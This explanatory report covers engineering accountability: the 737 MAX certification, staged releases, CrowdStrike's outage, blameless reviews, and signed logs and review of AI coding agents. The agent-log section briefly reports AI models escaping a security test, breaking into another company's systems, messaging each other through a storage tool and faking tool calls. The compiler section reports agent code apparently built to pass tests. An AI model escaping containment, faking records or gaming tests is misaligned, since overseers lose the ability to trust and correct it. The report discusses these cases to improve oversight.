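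EASA proposed its first detailed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover AI that assists people or works with them and leave generative AI for later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments in September 2026, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its guidance that extends to advanced automation, where the human user may not be present during the operation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as work separate from this rulemaking.

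The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for trained systems that go into aircraft. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. Even after it is published, a company that wants a coding agent to write conventional flight software will mainly have to satisfy DO-178C and DO-330. The company should describe the agent in the plan it submits before the first audit, including who will check the agent's work and which tools they will rely on, so that the regulator can object before the agent writes anything.

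## How the Boeing 737 MAX was approved

A regulator can object only to a design it understands. Boeing submitted plans and safety assessments for the 737 MAX, Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA signed many of them, and the FAA approved the airplane in March 2017. By March 2019, two MAX airplanes had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The best technical account of the approval is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned it from a team of specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. None of the team's FAA members had worked on approving the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is better on who knew what, because its investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Staff of the committee's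 Democratic majority wrote it, and it is much harsher than the technical review, but it quotes Boeing's emails and includes some of Boeing's replies.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines tended to push it higher. In one required test, a tight turn at high speed, the control column became easier to pull when it should have kept resisting. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

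MCAS activated based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The airplane has a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots fought it until the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, 13 minutes after takeoff, with 189 people on board. The FAA let the MAX keep flying and reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the stabilizer's motor, as the procedure required, but the airplane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air.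 The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

### A rating that depended on the pilots

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to notice and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to correct easily. Boeing therefore rated a false activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme maneuvers, but not catastrophic in either case.

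The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure. It also cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the problem. On the accident flights, the bad sensor set off several other warnings, including shaking of the control column. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of this at once.

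The rating mattered because FAA guidance doesn't allow the failure of one part to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had rated a false activation as catastrophic, it could hardly have relied on one sensor. A failure rated hazardous only had to be rarer than about one in 10 million flight hours. Boeing met that limit partly by assuming the airplane would be in the relevant flight conditions only one-thousandth of the time, which meant the failure itself could happen once in 10,000 hours. The review team objected that this was not a standard way to show that a system is safe.

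Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second response time from the start. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating, since some pilots might not recognize the problem quickly enough, but they didn't raise it. Boeing recorded the slow response in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four employees authorized to act for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received those documents. No rule specifically required them to tell the agency, and the committee found no sign that any of them did.

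The safeguard that failed was the interface between the software and the pilots. MCAS was safe only if pilots reacted in time, and Boeing had no good evidence that they would. Pilots couldn't object to this assumption because their manual didn't mention MCAS.

A second interface, between the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS, escaped attention because the sensors were the same as on the previous 737. The FAA's rules for modified airplanes required Boeing to examine each change and whatever the change affected. MCAS relied on the sensors but didn't affect them, so the rules didn't cover them. A false sensor reading, which had once caused only misleading warnings and displays, could now make MCAS move the tail. Members of the review team recommended that the rules also cover the parts that affect a change.

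### A redesign without a new safety assessment

Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS novel, partly because the company had already put a version of it on a military tanker. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

The first version of MCAS on the MAX worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, which took about two seconds. It activated only when there was both a high angle of attack and a strong G-force of the kind passengers feel in a tight turn, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not set it off in a gentle climb.

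In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Air pushes less on a slow airplane's tail, so the stabilizer had to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on this movement to 2.5 degrees and removed the second condition, so MCAS could activate at ordinary G-forces. One activation could now last about nine seconds, more than twice as long as pilots were expected to need to respond, and MCAS could then activate again. The MAX program's general manager and its chief project engineer approved the redesign on 30 March 2016.

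Boeing didn't update its safety assessment when it expanded the software to work at low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this through the revisions of the software's requirements. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA approved the airplane with Revision E. The assessment covered the requirements only up to Revision C, and the review team saw no documented safety analysis of the later software. Boeing also left the expansion out of its certification plans, which told the FAA how Boeing would show that the design met the rules.

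Boeing reasoned that high speed was the more dangerous case, and that repeated activations were no worse than one because the pilots would correct the stabilizer after each. The first reason may have been right about how hard MCAS could push at a given moment, but it didn't account for how long the system could keep pushing. The second relied on the same untested assumption about pilots.

Boeing also relied on an earlier analysis of what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave wrong readings. It had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so it didn't redo the analysis when it added MCAS. But the analysis had never separately covered wrong readings from a single sensor, the failure that brought down both airplanes.

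This was a failure of change control, and probably the easiest one to prevent. A sensible rule would reopen a safety assessment whenever a number used in it changed. A clerk who didn't understand stalls could have noticed that 0.6 had become 2.5, and an engineer would then have had to explain in writing why the old rating still applied.

### A function without an owner

Many of the MAX documents were revisions of documents for the previous 737, which were organized around that airplane's systems. MCAS involved more than one of those systems, so its description was spread across several documents. Boeing's safety analyses were divided in the same way, and nobody assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing kept important assumptions about pilots on internal sheets, separate from the requirements. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design.

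Each reader could therefore check a section properly and still miss the danger. Even the chief project engineer didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly when he approved it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. He had the authority to approve the redesign but didn't know enough about it to answer for it. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how systems would work together, but the pilots depended on fragmented information from the engineers.

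Some of the confusion may have been deliberate. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. Both accounts can be true. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew of MCAS, but that Boeing had given the details in pieces to disconnected groups.

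### Approvers without enough information

The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing's internal unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It kept approval of the two main safety assessments that covered MCAS until December, when it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and simultaneously delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the airplane two months later.

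Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with about two technical staff for each Boeing airplane program. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The review team believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can prove this, but none of the 88 papers that the FAA and Boeing wrote on particular certification issues for the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

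Boeing's internal checks weren't very independent either. The teams that designed each system also assessed its safety, and the review couldn't identify a separate safety group. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf. If they had a concern, they had to try to resolve it within their unit before involving the agency's experts.

Engineers asked about sensor failure at least twice during development. In December 2015, an FAA-authorized engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer, and another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague thought the pilot "could fight the MCAS input" until the stabilizer was badly out of position,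 but didn't consider this a safety problem. Participants in a meeting that month decided that no redesign was necessary.

Boeing later said its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage a faulty sensor with well-known techniques. So the concerns reached people with relevant expertise, who dismissed them because they shared the assumption behind the original rating. It would have helped if someone outside the program could have demanded a simulator test in which a crew faced a faulty sensor and all the resulting warnings without advance notice.

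### Refusing a description in fragments

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own approval of MCAS. According to the House committee, the FAA found in a draft of the review that there were gaps in what Boeing had provided but no violation of the rules. The FAA also concluded that an independent reviewer couldn't have understood the whole MCAS function from the safety assessment, so Boeing could comply without giving the FAA a description that one person could follow.

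The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that the FAA refuse to accept a function's description if it is split among several documents. This rule is attractive because it takes little expertise to enforce. An overworked FAA engineer may be unable to tell whether a stabilizer limit is safe, but she can tell that she needs four documents to find out what the software does. Sending the documents back also makes the company assemble the description, and someone there may notice a safety problem while doing it.

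The rule would be too strict if taken literally. Detailed designs for a large system have to be in separate documents, and copying them into one creates another version that can go out of date. The review itself accepted safety analyses in several documents if they are well organized and examine the function as a whole. A workable rule would require a short master description of each function that can move the controls, listing the inputs, the limits, what happens when each input is wrong and what the pilots must do, with links to the details. A named person should own the description, and an engineer who has never seen the system should be able to use it to find out, for example, what happens if a sensor sticks.

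The recommendation for a single document should also require change control. If Boeing had written such a document for MCAS in 2015 and never updated it, the FAA would have had a clear but outdated description of software that could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees.

### The criminal case

In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, and that this deception affected what the agency required in pilots' manuals and training. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. In return, the department deferred the prosecution. The charge did not cover the choice of a single sensor or the outdated safety assessment, so a trial might never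 have examined either closely.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only person to stand trial. He had asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual hours after his superiors approved the redesign. The House committee couldn't determine whether he knew about the redesign when he made the request. That November, he told a colleague that MCAS was now active at low speed and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change and that prosecutors wanted a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

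The case against Boeing reopened in May 2024, when the Justice Department found that the company had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the judge rejected the deal in December. In May 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he disagreed with the decision to drop it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

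Thirty-one families asked an appeals court to revive the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights in making the 2025 agreement, and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to decide whether the dismissal itself was right. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

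Families have done better in civil courts. An Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN worker killed in the Ethiopian crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). But Boeing has accepted liability for that crash, so juries decide how much it must pay and have little need to establish who made which mistake.

### Changes in law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which protects company employees who act on the FAA's behalf, also requires makers of large airplanes to disclose safety-critical information. This includes the functions and failure modes of any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the crew, a description that fits MCAS almost exactly. A maker can no longer avoid disclosing such a system by calling it an addition to an old one.

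The Act also barred the FAA from approving large airplanes after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew. Two more MAX versions were going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted them that month but required safety improvements across the MAX fleet. In 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on safety assessments, more than 20 years after an advisory group had recommended changes.

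Boeing also changed MCAS before the MAX returned to service. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

### Individuals and the organization

Many of the victims' families believe the people responsible escaped punishment. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, but he left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. Without admitting wrongdoing, he later paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors. Prosecutors charged no senior executive. The 2021 agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, which left most of the blame with two technical pilots.

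The technical evidence fits that account poorly. If Forkner had told the FAA everything he knew, pilots might have received better training, which could have saved lives. But the airplane would still have had software that one faulty sensor could set off, and a safety assessment for an earlier design. Those faults came from several teams, a hurried program, scattered documents and a regulator with too few engineers. Replacing any one person would probably not have fixed them. The causes were mainly organizational, so fining the company makes more sense than imprisoning a pilot.

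Individuals can still be held accountable. The problem of many hands is less severe here than usual, because the records connect particular people to particular decisions. Two managers approved the redesign. Engineers decided that it needed no new safety assessment, and others closed the questions about the faulty sensor. Most of them probably believed the airplane was safe, so a criminal court was the wrong place to judge them, because it generally has to find intent beyond reasonable doubt. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, Missouri could take away the engineers' licenses without proving that they meant any harm. Most aircraft engineers have no license, but a manufacturer or the FAA can still take away a person's authority to approve designs. Before doing so, it should ask each approver what they knew about MCAS when they signed and what they did to find out the rest.

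## Releasing code in stages and tracing failures

Boeing approved the MAX based on a prediction about pilots, and two crashes proved it wrong. Engineers at a large online service make many smaller predictions every day and also get many wrong. They can tolerate these mistakes because they arrange for most of them to reach few people and last only minutes. Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's reliability engineers have seen so many outages start with a release that they now assume any new release may contain bugs. The person who approves a release can then be accountable for a more modest claim, that the company will notice any harm quickly and can undo it.

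### A release, step by step

Suppose an engineer changes how a shopping site calculates delivery charges. After a reviewer approves the change, a build system turns the code into a program and runs automated tests on it. The tests can't catch every bug, because the test servers differ from the real ones and customers do things nobody thought of.

The company first installs the new version on a few servers, called the canary after the birds miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* treats this as an experiment in which the canary might handle 5% of requests while the old version, the control, handles the rest. If the canary fails more often or responds more slowly than the control, the release system sends all the traffic back to the old version, perhaps automatically. Otherwise, it installs the new version on more servers in several steps, repeating the comparison at each.

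Both versions have to run at the same time. If the company replaced the old version everywhere on Monday and compared the results with Sunday's, the differences would mostly reflect who the customers were on each day. Engineers also need separate figures for each version. If the canary handles 5% of the traffic and 20% of its requests fail, those failures make up only 1% of all requests, and someone watching the total might mistake them for normal variation.

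Google recommends comparing no more than about a dozen measures, chosen because users would notice if they got worse. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise harmlessly, and engineers who get too many false alarms start ignoring the canary. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time, so that engineers know which release caused a problem. A company that releases 20 times a day can therefore give each canary at most 72 minutes. Canaries that run at night may miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

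Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, Google's navigation app, estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is a worthwhile gain, but other methods are needed to prevent the rest.

### How many users a fault reaches

Suppose a site has 10 million users and releases a new version in four stages. The table compares a common fault with a rare one, assuming that everyone on the new version uses the site once during each stage.

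| Stage | Users on the new version | Users hit if the fault affects 1 in 5 | Users hit if it affects 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100 |

The company should notice the common fault within minutes of starting the first stage, long before it reaches 20,000 people. The rare fault hits one person on average in that stage, with a 37% chance of hitting nobody. The company would need about 300,000 users on the new version to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

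A single occurrence of the fault probably isn't enough to reveal it. If 1 user in 1,000 normally hits an error, the first stage produces about 100 errors, give or take 10 by chance, and the fault adds one more. After the full release, it adds 100 to about 10,000, an increase that chance could also produce. Comparing error counts may therefore never expose the fault unless it leaves a distinctive trace, such as a new kind of crash. Users' complaints may be a better source. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that uses language models to group complaints from support requests, forums and social media, and to report possible outages that the usual measurements missed.

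### Error budgets

A company also needs a rule for when to stop releasing. Google's teams set a target for each service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treat the other 0.1% as an error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to an online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. If more fail, the team stops all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review.

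With steady traffic, a release that failed 20% of all requests would use up the four-week error budget in about 3.4 hours. If the fault were only in a canary serving 5% of traffic, the budget would last about 67 hours, giving engineers much more time to notice.

The budget settles arguments between people who want new features and people who have to keep the service running, because an engineer who wants to stop releases can point to a number her managers accepted in advance. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer, so a named person answers for any exception.

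Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and some will almost inevitably break things when releases resume. Coding agents could add many more changes to that backlog, so the team should assign them reliability work during a freeze or switch them off.

The length of the freeze can also be arbitrary. Under the rule in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, the budget can reset at the end of the month, so an outage on the 30th might stop releases for a day, while the same outage on the 2nd might stop them for four weeks. Google Cloud prefers a rolling period for this reason.

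A more serious weakness is that the budget in Thurgood's example counts only failed requests. If the game shows one player another player's private messages, the request has still succeeded, so it doesn't count against the budget.

### Faults that staged release misses

Security holes often make a canary's results look good. If a programmer forgets a permission check, requests that should fail will succeed, and the canary may have fewer errors than the control. Google notes that its canary calculations don't cover incidents such as data leaks. An attacker may need only one faulty server to steal every password, so running the new version on only 1% of servers doesn't limit the loss to 1%.

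The canary and the control usually share a database, so damage to data can spread beyond the canary. If the canary writes bad records and the control reads them, both get worse and the comparison shows little difference. Google therefore recommends also checking each version against a fixed target. Going back to the old version doesn't repair the records, and if the new version changed their format, the old one may be unable to read them.

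Some faults take longer to appear than any canary release lasts. A program may slowly use up memory and crash after ten days, or contain a mistake in code that runs only at the end of the month. Other faults do immediate damage that nobody can reverse, such as sending payments to the wrong people or emails to a million customers.

Engineers can make some of these changes reversible. They can keep deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, and practice restoring backups. They can change a data format in two releases, the first of which only lets the program read both the old and new formats. Changes that remain irreversible need careful checking beforehand, much as a chip design does. A company that automatically approves low-risk changes should exclude irreversible ones, however small.

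### CrowdStrike's twenty-first input

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The company's sensor, a program on each computer, looks for signs of an attack. New versions go through extensive tests. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of patterns for the sensor to look for, so the company can respond quickly to new kinds of attack. It classes these files as configuration data, not code.

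In February 2024 the company added a new type of pattern. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for it, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every pattern in the automated tests had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The first patterns sent to customers also had the wildcard and worked well.

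One of the patterns sent out on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the pattern first, but it also expected 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read a value past the end of its list and crashed. Because the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed with it.

As with the spoiler sensor and its software, nobody had compared what one part supplied with what the other expected. The Content Validator couldn't find the mismatch because it relied on the wrong number in the definitions. The uneventful releases that spring were weak evidence, since none had used the 21st field.

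CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had first sent the file to about 8,500 computers, 0.1% of those that eventually crashed, it would almost certainly have seen the problem within minutes. Testing the new pattern on one computer would probably have revealed the problem too. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. It took ten days to get about 99% of the sensors back online.

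These files protect customers from attacks that may already be under way, which is the best argument for skipping the stages, but a first stage of ten minutes would have delayed that protection very little. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also now checks the number of inputs both when it builds the sensor and when the sensor runs, and has added tests that put a real value in each field.

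The analysis explains the mechanism much better than the decisions. Its finding on staged release is one sentence, which says that each pattern should go out in stages. It doesn't explain who had decided that staging was unnecessary, or why.

### From a failure to a change

After reversing a bad release, engineers still have to find the change that caused the fault. If they can reproduce the fault, they can test the version halfway through the recent changes, see which half introduced it, and repeat. This takes about ten tests for 1,000 changes and about twelve for 4,000, so it should stay practical even with the amount of code that agents write.

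Reversing a release works less well. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes follow the faulty one, going back to the last good version also removes any bug fixes and security patches among them. As alternatives, they recommend feature flags, which are switches that turn off one piece of code and leave the rest alone, and repairs that AI writes on the spot. Flags seem safer, because engineers can test the "off" position in advance, while a repair written during an outage is another new change.

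They also expect the waiting periods in staged releases to become bottlenecks as AI multiplies the number of changes, and want faster automatic checks. These would help with crashes and errors, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for a fault that takes a day to appear.

AI can also speed up investigations. In a controlled comparison at Google, engineers who were given an AI-generated guess at an incident's cause ended the disruption 10% sooner on average.

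### Reviews without blame

After engineers find the faulty change, they still need to learn why competent people let it through. John Allspaw, then a senior engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, popularized the blameless review as a way to find out. According to the Quartz article *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, the engineers involved describe in detail what they did, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment.

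*Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway* mainly argues that punishing engineers for failures starts a cycle that deprives a company of information. When a company punishes one engineer, others stop giving details about their own mistakes, and managers know less about how people really work. Dangers then stay hidden, which makes the next failure more likely.

A blameless review seems to remove the possible consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that software failures are much more frequent than those in aviation and medicine and usually less serious, and that nobody goes to jail for them, so they are a normal way for people to learn and to answer for their work. If nobody may say whose mistake it was, the person who made it may never improve. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture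 really blameless?* describes teams that stop any discussion of a colleague's error and so never find its cause.

That last practice defeats the purpose of the review, since the person who made the mistake usually knows most about it. Allspaw didn't promise immunity. On his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013), he answered "no" and then "maybe" to the question of whether everyone gets off the hook, and described the aim as balancing safety and accountability. The evidence on both sides is mostly experience at particular companies. But the psychological research that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed supports Allspaw in one respect, because people tend to defend a decision if they learn only afterward that they must justify it. Fear of losing her job is enough to keep an engineer quiet, even if she doesn't fear jail.

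Aviation has a workable compromise. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot promptly reports it to a confidential program run by NASA, but it doesn't do this for deliberate violations. A company could likewise protect engineers who give prompt and honest accounts, and still dismiss people for recklessness or for hiding evidence. It would have to settle those cases outside the review, because otherwise engineers would treat every review as a disciplinary hearing.

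The team may also face consequences, such as having to stop releasing features and fix the cause. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this emphasis "forward-looking accountability". It works only if the fixes happen, and Stay SaaSy observes that teams often give them medium priority and sometimes forget them. To guard against this, Thurgood requires each review to produce at least one top-priority task. Managers can check whether blameless reviews have become an excuse by counting how many of last year's tasks are still open.

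In some outages, no one can sensibly be blamed. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to preventing major outages in which no single component fails, as in the spoiler example, where both parts met their contracts.

### What build records prove

A review of this kind depends on the author explaining what she was thinking. An agent can't do that after its session ends, and a new session of the same model can only guess at the reasons from whatever records remain.

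Many companies already keep a record called build provenance. The build system calculates a digest of the finished program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs a statement linking the digest to the version of the source code it used. Anyone who receives the program can recalculate the digest and check the signature. Farrag and Saber note that the main tools and standards for this, in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, show that a step ran and who ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change.

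The back door in xz shows both the value and the limits of a provenance record. Part of the back door was in the release files but not in the public repository, so a record that tied the release to the repository could have exposed the difference. But Jia Tan could have put that part in the repository too, in which case the record would have been accurate and the program would still have had a back door.

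A bill of materials lists a program's components, so it can help a company find every product that contains a vulnerable library. But it doesn't identify the agent session that added the library or the instructions the agent was following.

### Signed logs of agents' sessions

Kainan and Hershman propose to fill this gap by linking each commit to the sessions that produced it. Software outside the agent's control would log each session, including the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, and its tool calls and their results. When someone commits the code, the software would sign a statement listing the digests of those logs, the models and tools involved, an accountable owner and any human reviewers. A gate would then block the merge or release if the statement was missing, its signature was invalid or a log no longer matched its digest.

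An investigator could start from a faulty commit and read what the agent was told and what it tried. If a company learned that attackers had tampered with a tool, it could also search for every session that used the tool and check the resulting commits.

Keeping the log out of the agent's reach is a sensible precaution, because a log the agent can write is only the agent's own account of what it did. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent investigation that found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

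Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that the signature shows who produced the record and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the record is complete or true. It also can't stop someone from deleting the record. As with any approval, the reviewer's name doesn't show what the reviewer read. In Kainan and Hershman's worked example of a developer supervising an agent, the owner and the only reviewer are the same person, so a company that wants independent review would have to add its own rule.

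The proposal is also untested. It describes the components but reports no trial, and it was written by employees of JFrog, which sells the kind of storage the scheme requires. By their account, the agents in the July incident used an installation of Artifactory, a JFrog product, to pass messages to each other. The design is reasonable, but a buyer should ask to see it help with a real failure before buying.

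### Whether the logs help

A full log can run to hundreds of thousands of words, and people seem to get little from reading it raw. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) reports a study in which twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates tried to find bugs in the programs that run coding agents. Those with raw logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, while those with a tool that summarized each step and showed the resulting code changes succeeded in 6 of 10. One bug was hard to see in the log because one of the agent's tools had reported success without changing the code. The two groups scored about the same on general questions about what an agent had done.

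In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users complained that logs show symptoms, such as a failed command, but not what led to them. They also distrusted the agents' own summaries. In a controlled study by the same team, people understood sessions and diagnosed errors better with a visual display than with ordinary logs.

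*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports the largest effect. Ten developers identified the cause of an agent's failure 42% of the time from raw logs, 68% with an explanation from a general chatbot and 89% with a structured report. The tasks were simple, though, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, with planning failures given as 1 of 32 failures in one place and 43.8% in another.

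Most of this evidence comes from small groups, and none of the studies tested engineers on working out, months later, why an agent wrote code that had just failed. But in all of them, how a log was presented mattered a great deal.

A much larger study points the same way, although its reviewers were AI models. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had agents write 339 solutions to programming tasks, and another model listed 882 problems by comparing the solutions with known good ones. AI reviewers who saw only the code and the changes found 23.0% of the problems. Reviewers who also had the full log read only about a tenth of it and found 25.9%, and in two of the six setups they did slightly worse than without it. When they first turned the log into a list of questions, each linked to the relevant events, they found 30.4%. Part of the gain may have come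 from the log's first entry, the original request, which the reviewers without a log did not see.

In one case, an agent wrote that its new code would still follow users' custom rules for converting data. The reviewer tested this claim and found that the code ignored the rules. An investigator can likewise collect an agent's assumptions from its log and test them against the code. She should still read the code separately, because in every setup the reviewers without logs found some problems that reviewers with the list of questions missed.

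## Signing off a system built by AI agents

Someone who approves an agent-built system has to judge thousands of changes before any of them has failed, while an investigator can spend a day on the log of one faulty change. In 2026, several teams explained how they came to trust systems written almost entirely by agents.

### A compiler for $20,000

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

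Each agent chose its own tasks, without a human or AI manager assigning them. It claimed a task by creating a small file named after it, solved the problem, merged its code with the others' and looked for the next task. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in that remainder, so each agent could look for a different bug.

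Carlini put most of his effort into tests like this one, and he doesn't say how much of the code anyone read. The compiler had clear limits. Even with all its optimizations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimizations off. It couldn't generate small enough code for one early step in starting Linux, so it called GCC for that step. New features and bug fixes also frequently broke things that had worked.

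Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, examined the source code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls it a competent textbook design, but found choices that seemed meant to pass the tests rather than to solve the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and thought the project's list of reported bugs confirmed this. An approver who saw only the 99% pass rate would not have known about this weakness.

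### A million lines in eleven days

The compiler was a research project, but millions of people depend on Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that Anthropic bought in December 2025. Sumner (2026), Bun's founder, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had Claude translate the tool's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. As many as 64 agents worked at once, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need more than four hours to read that much.

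Two more Claude sessions reviewed each change. They saw the code but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found that new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, freed memory while another library was still using it.

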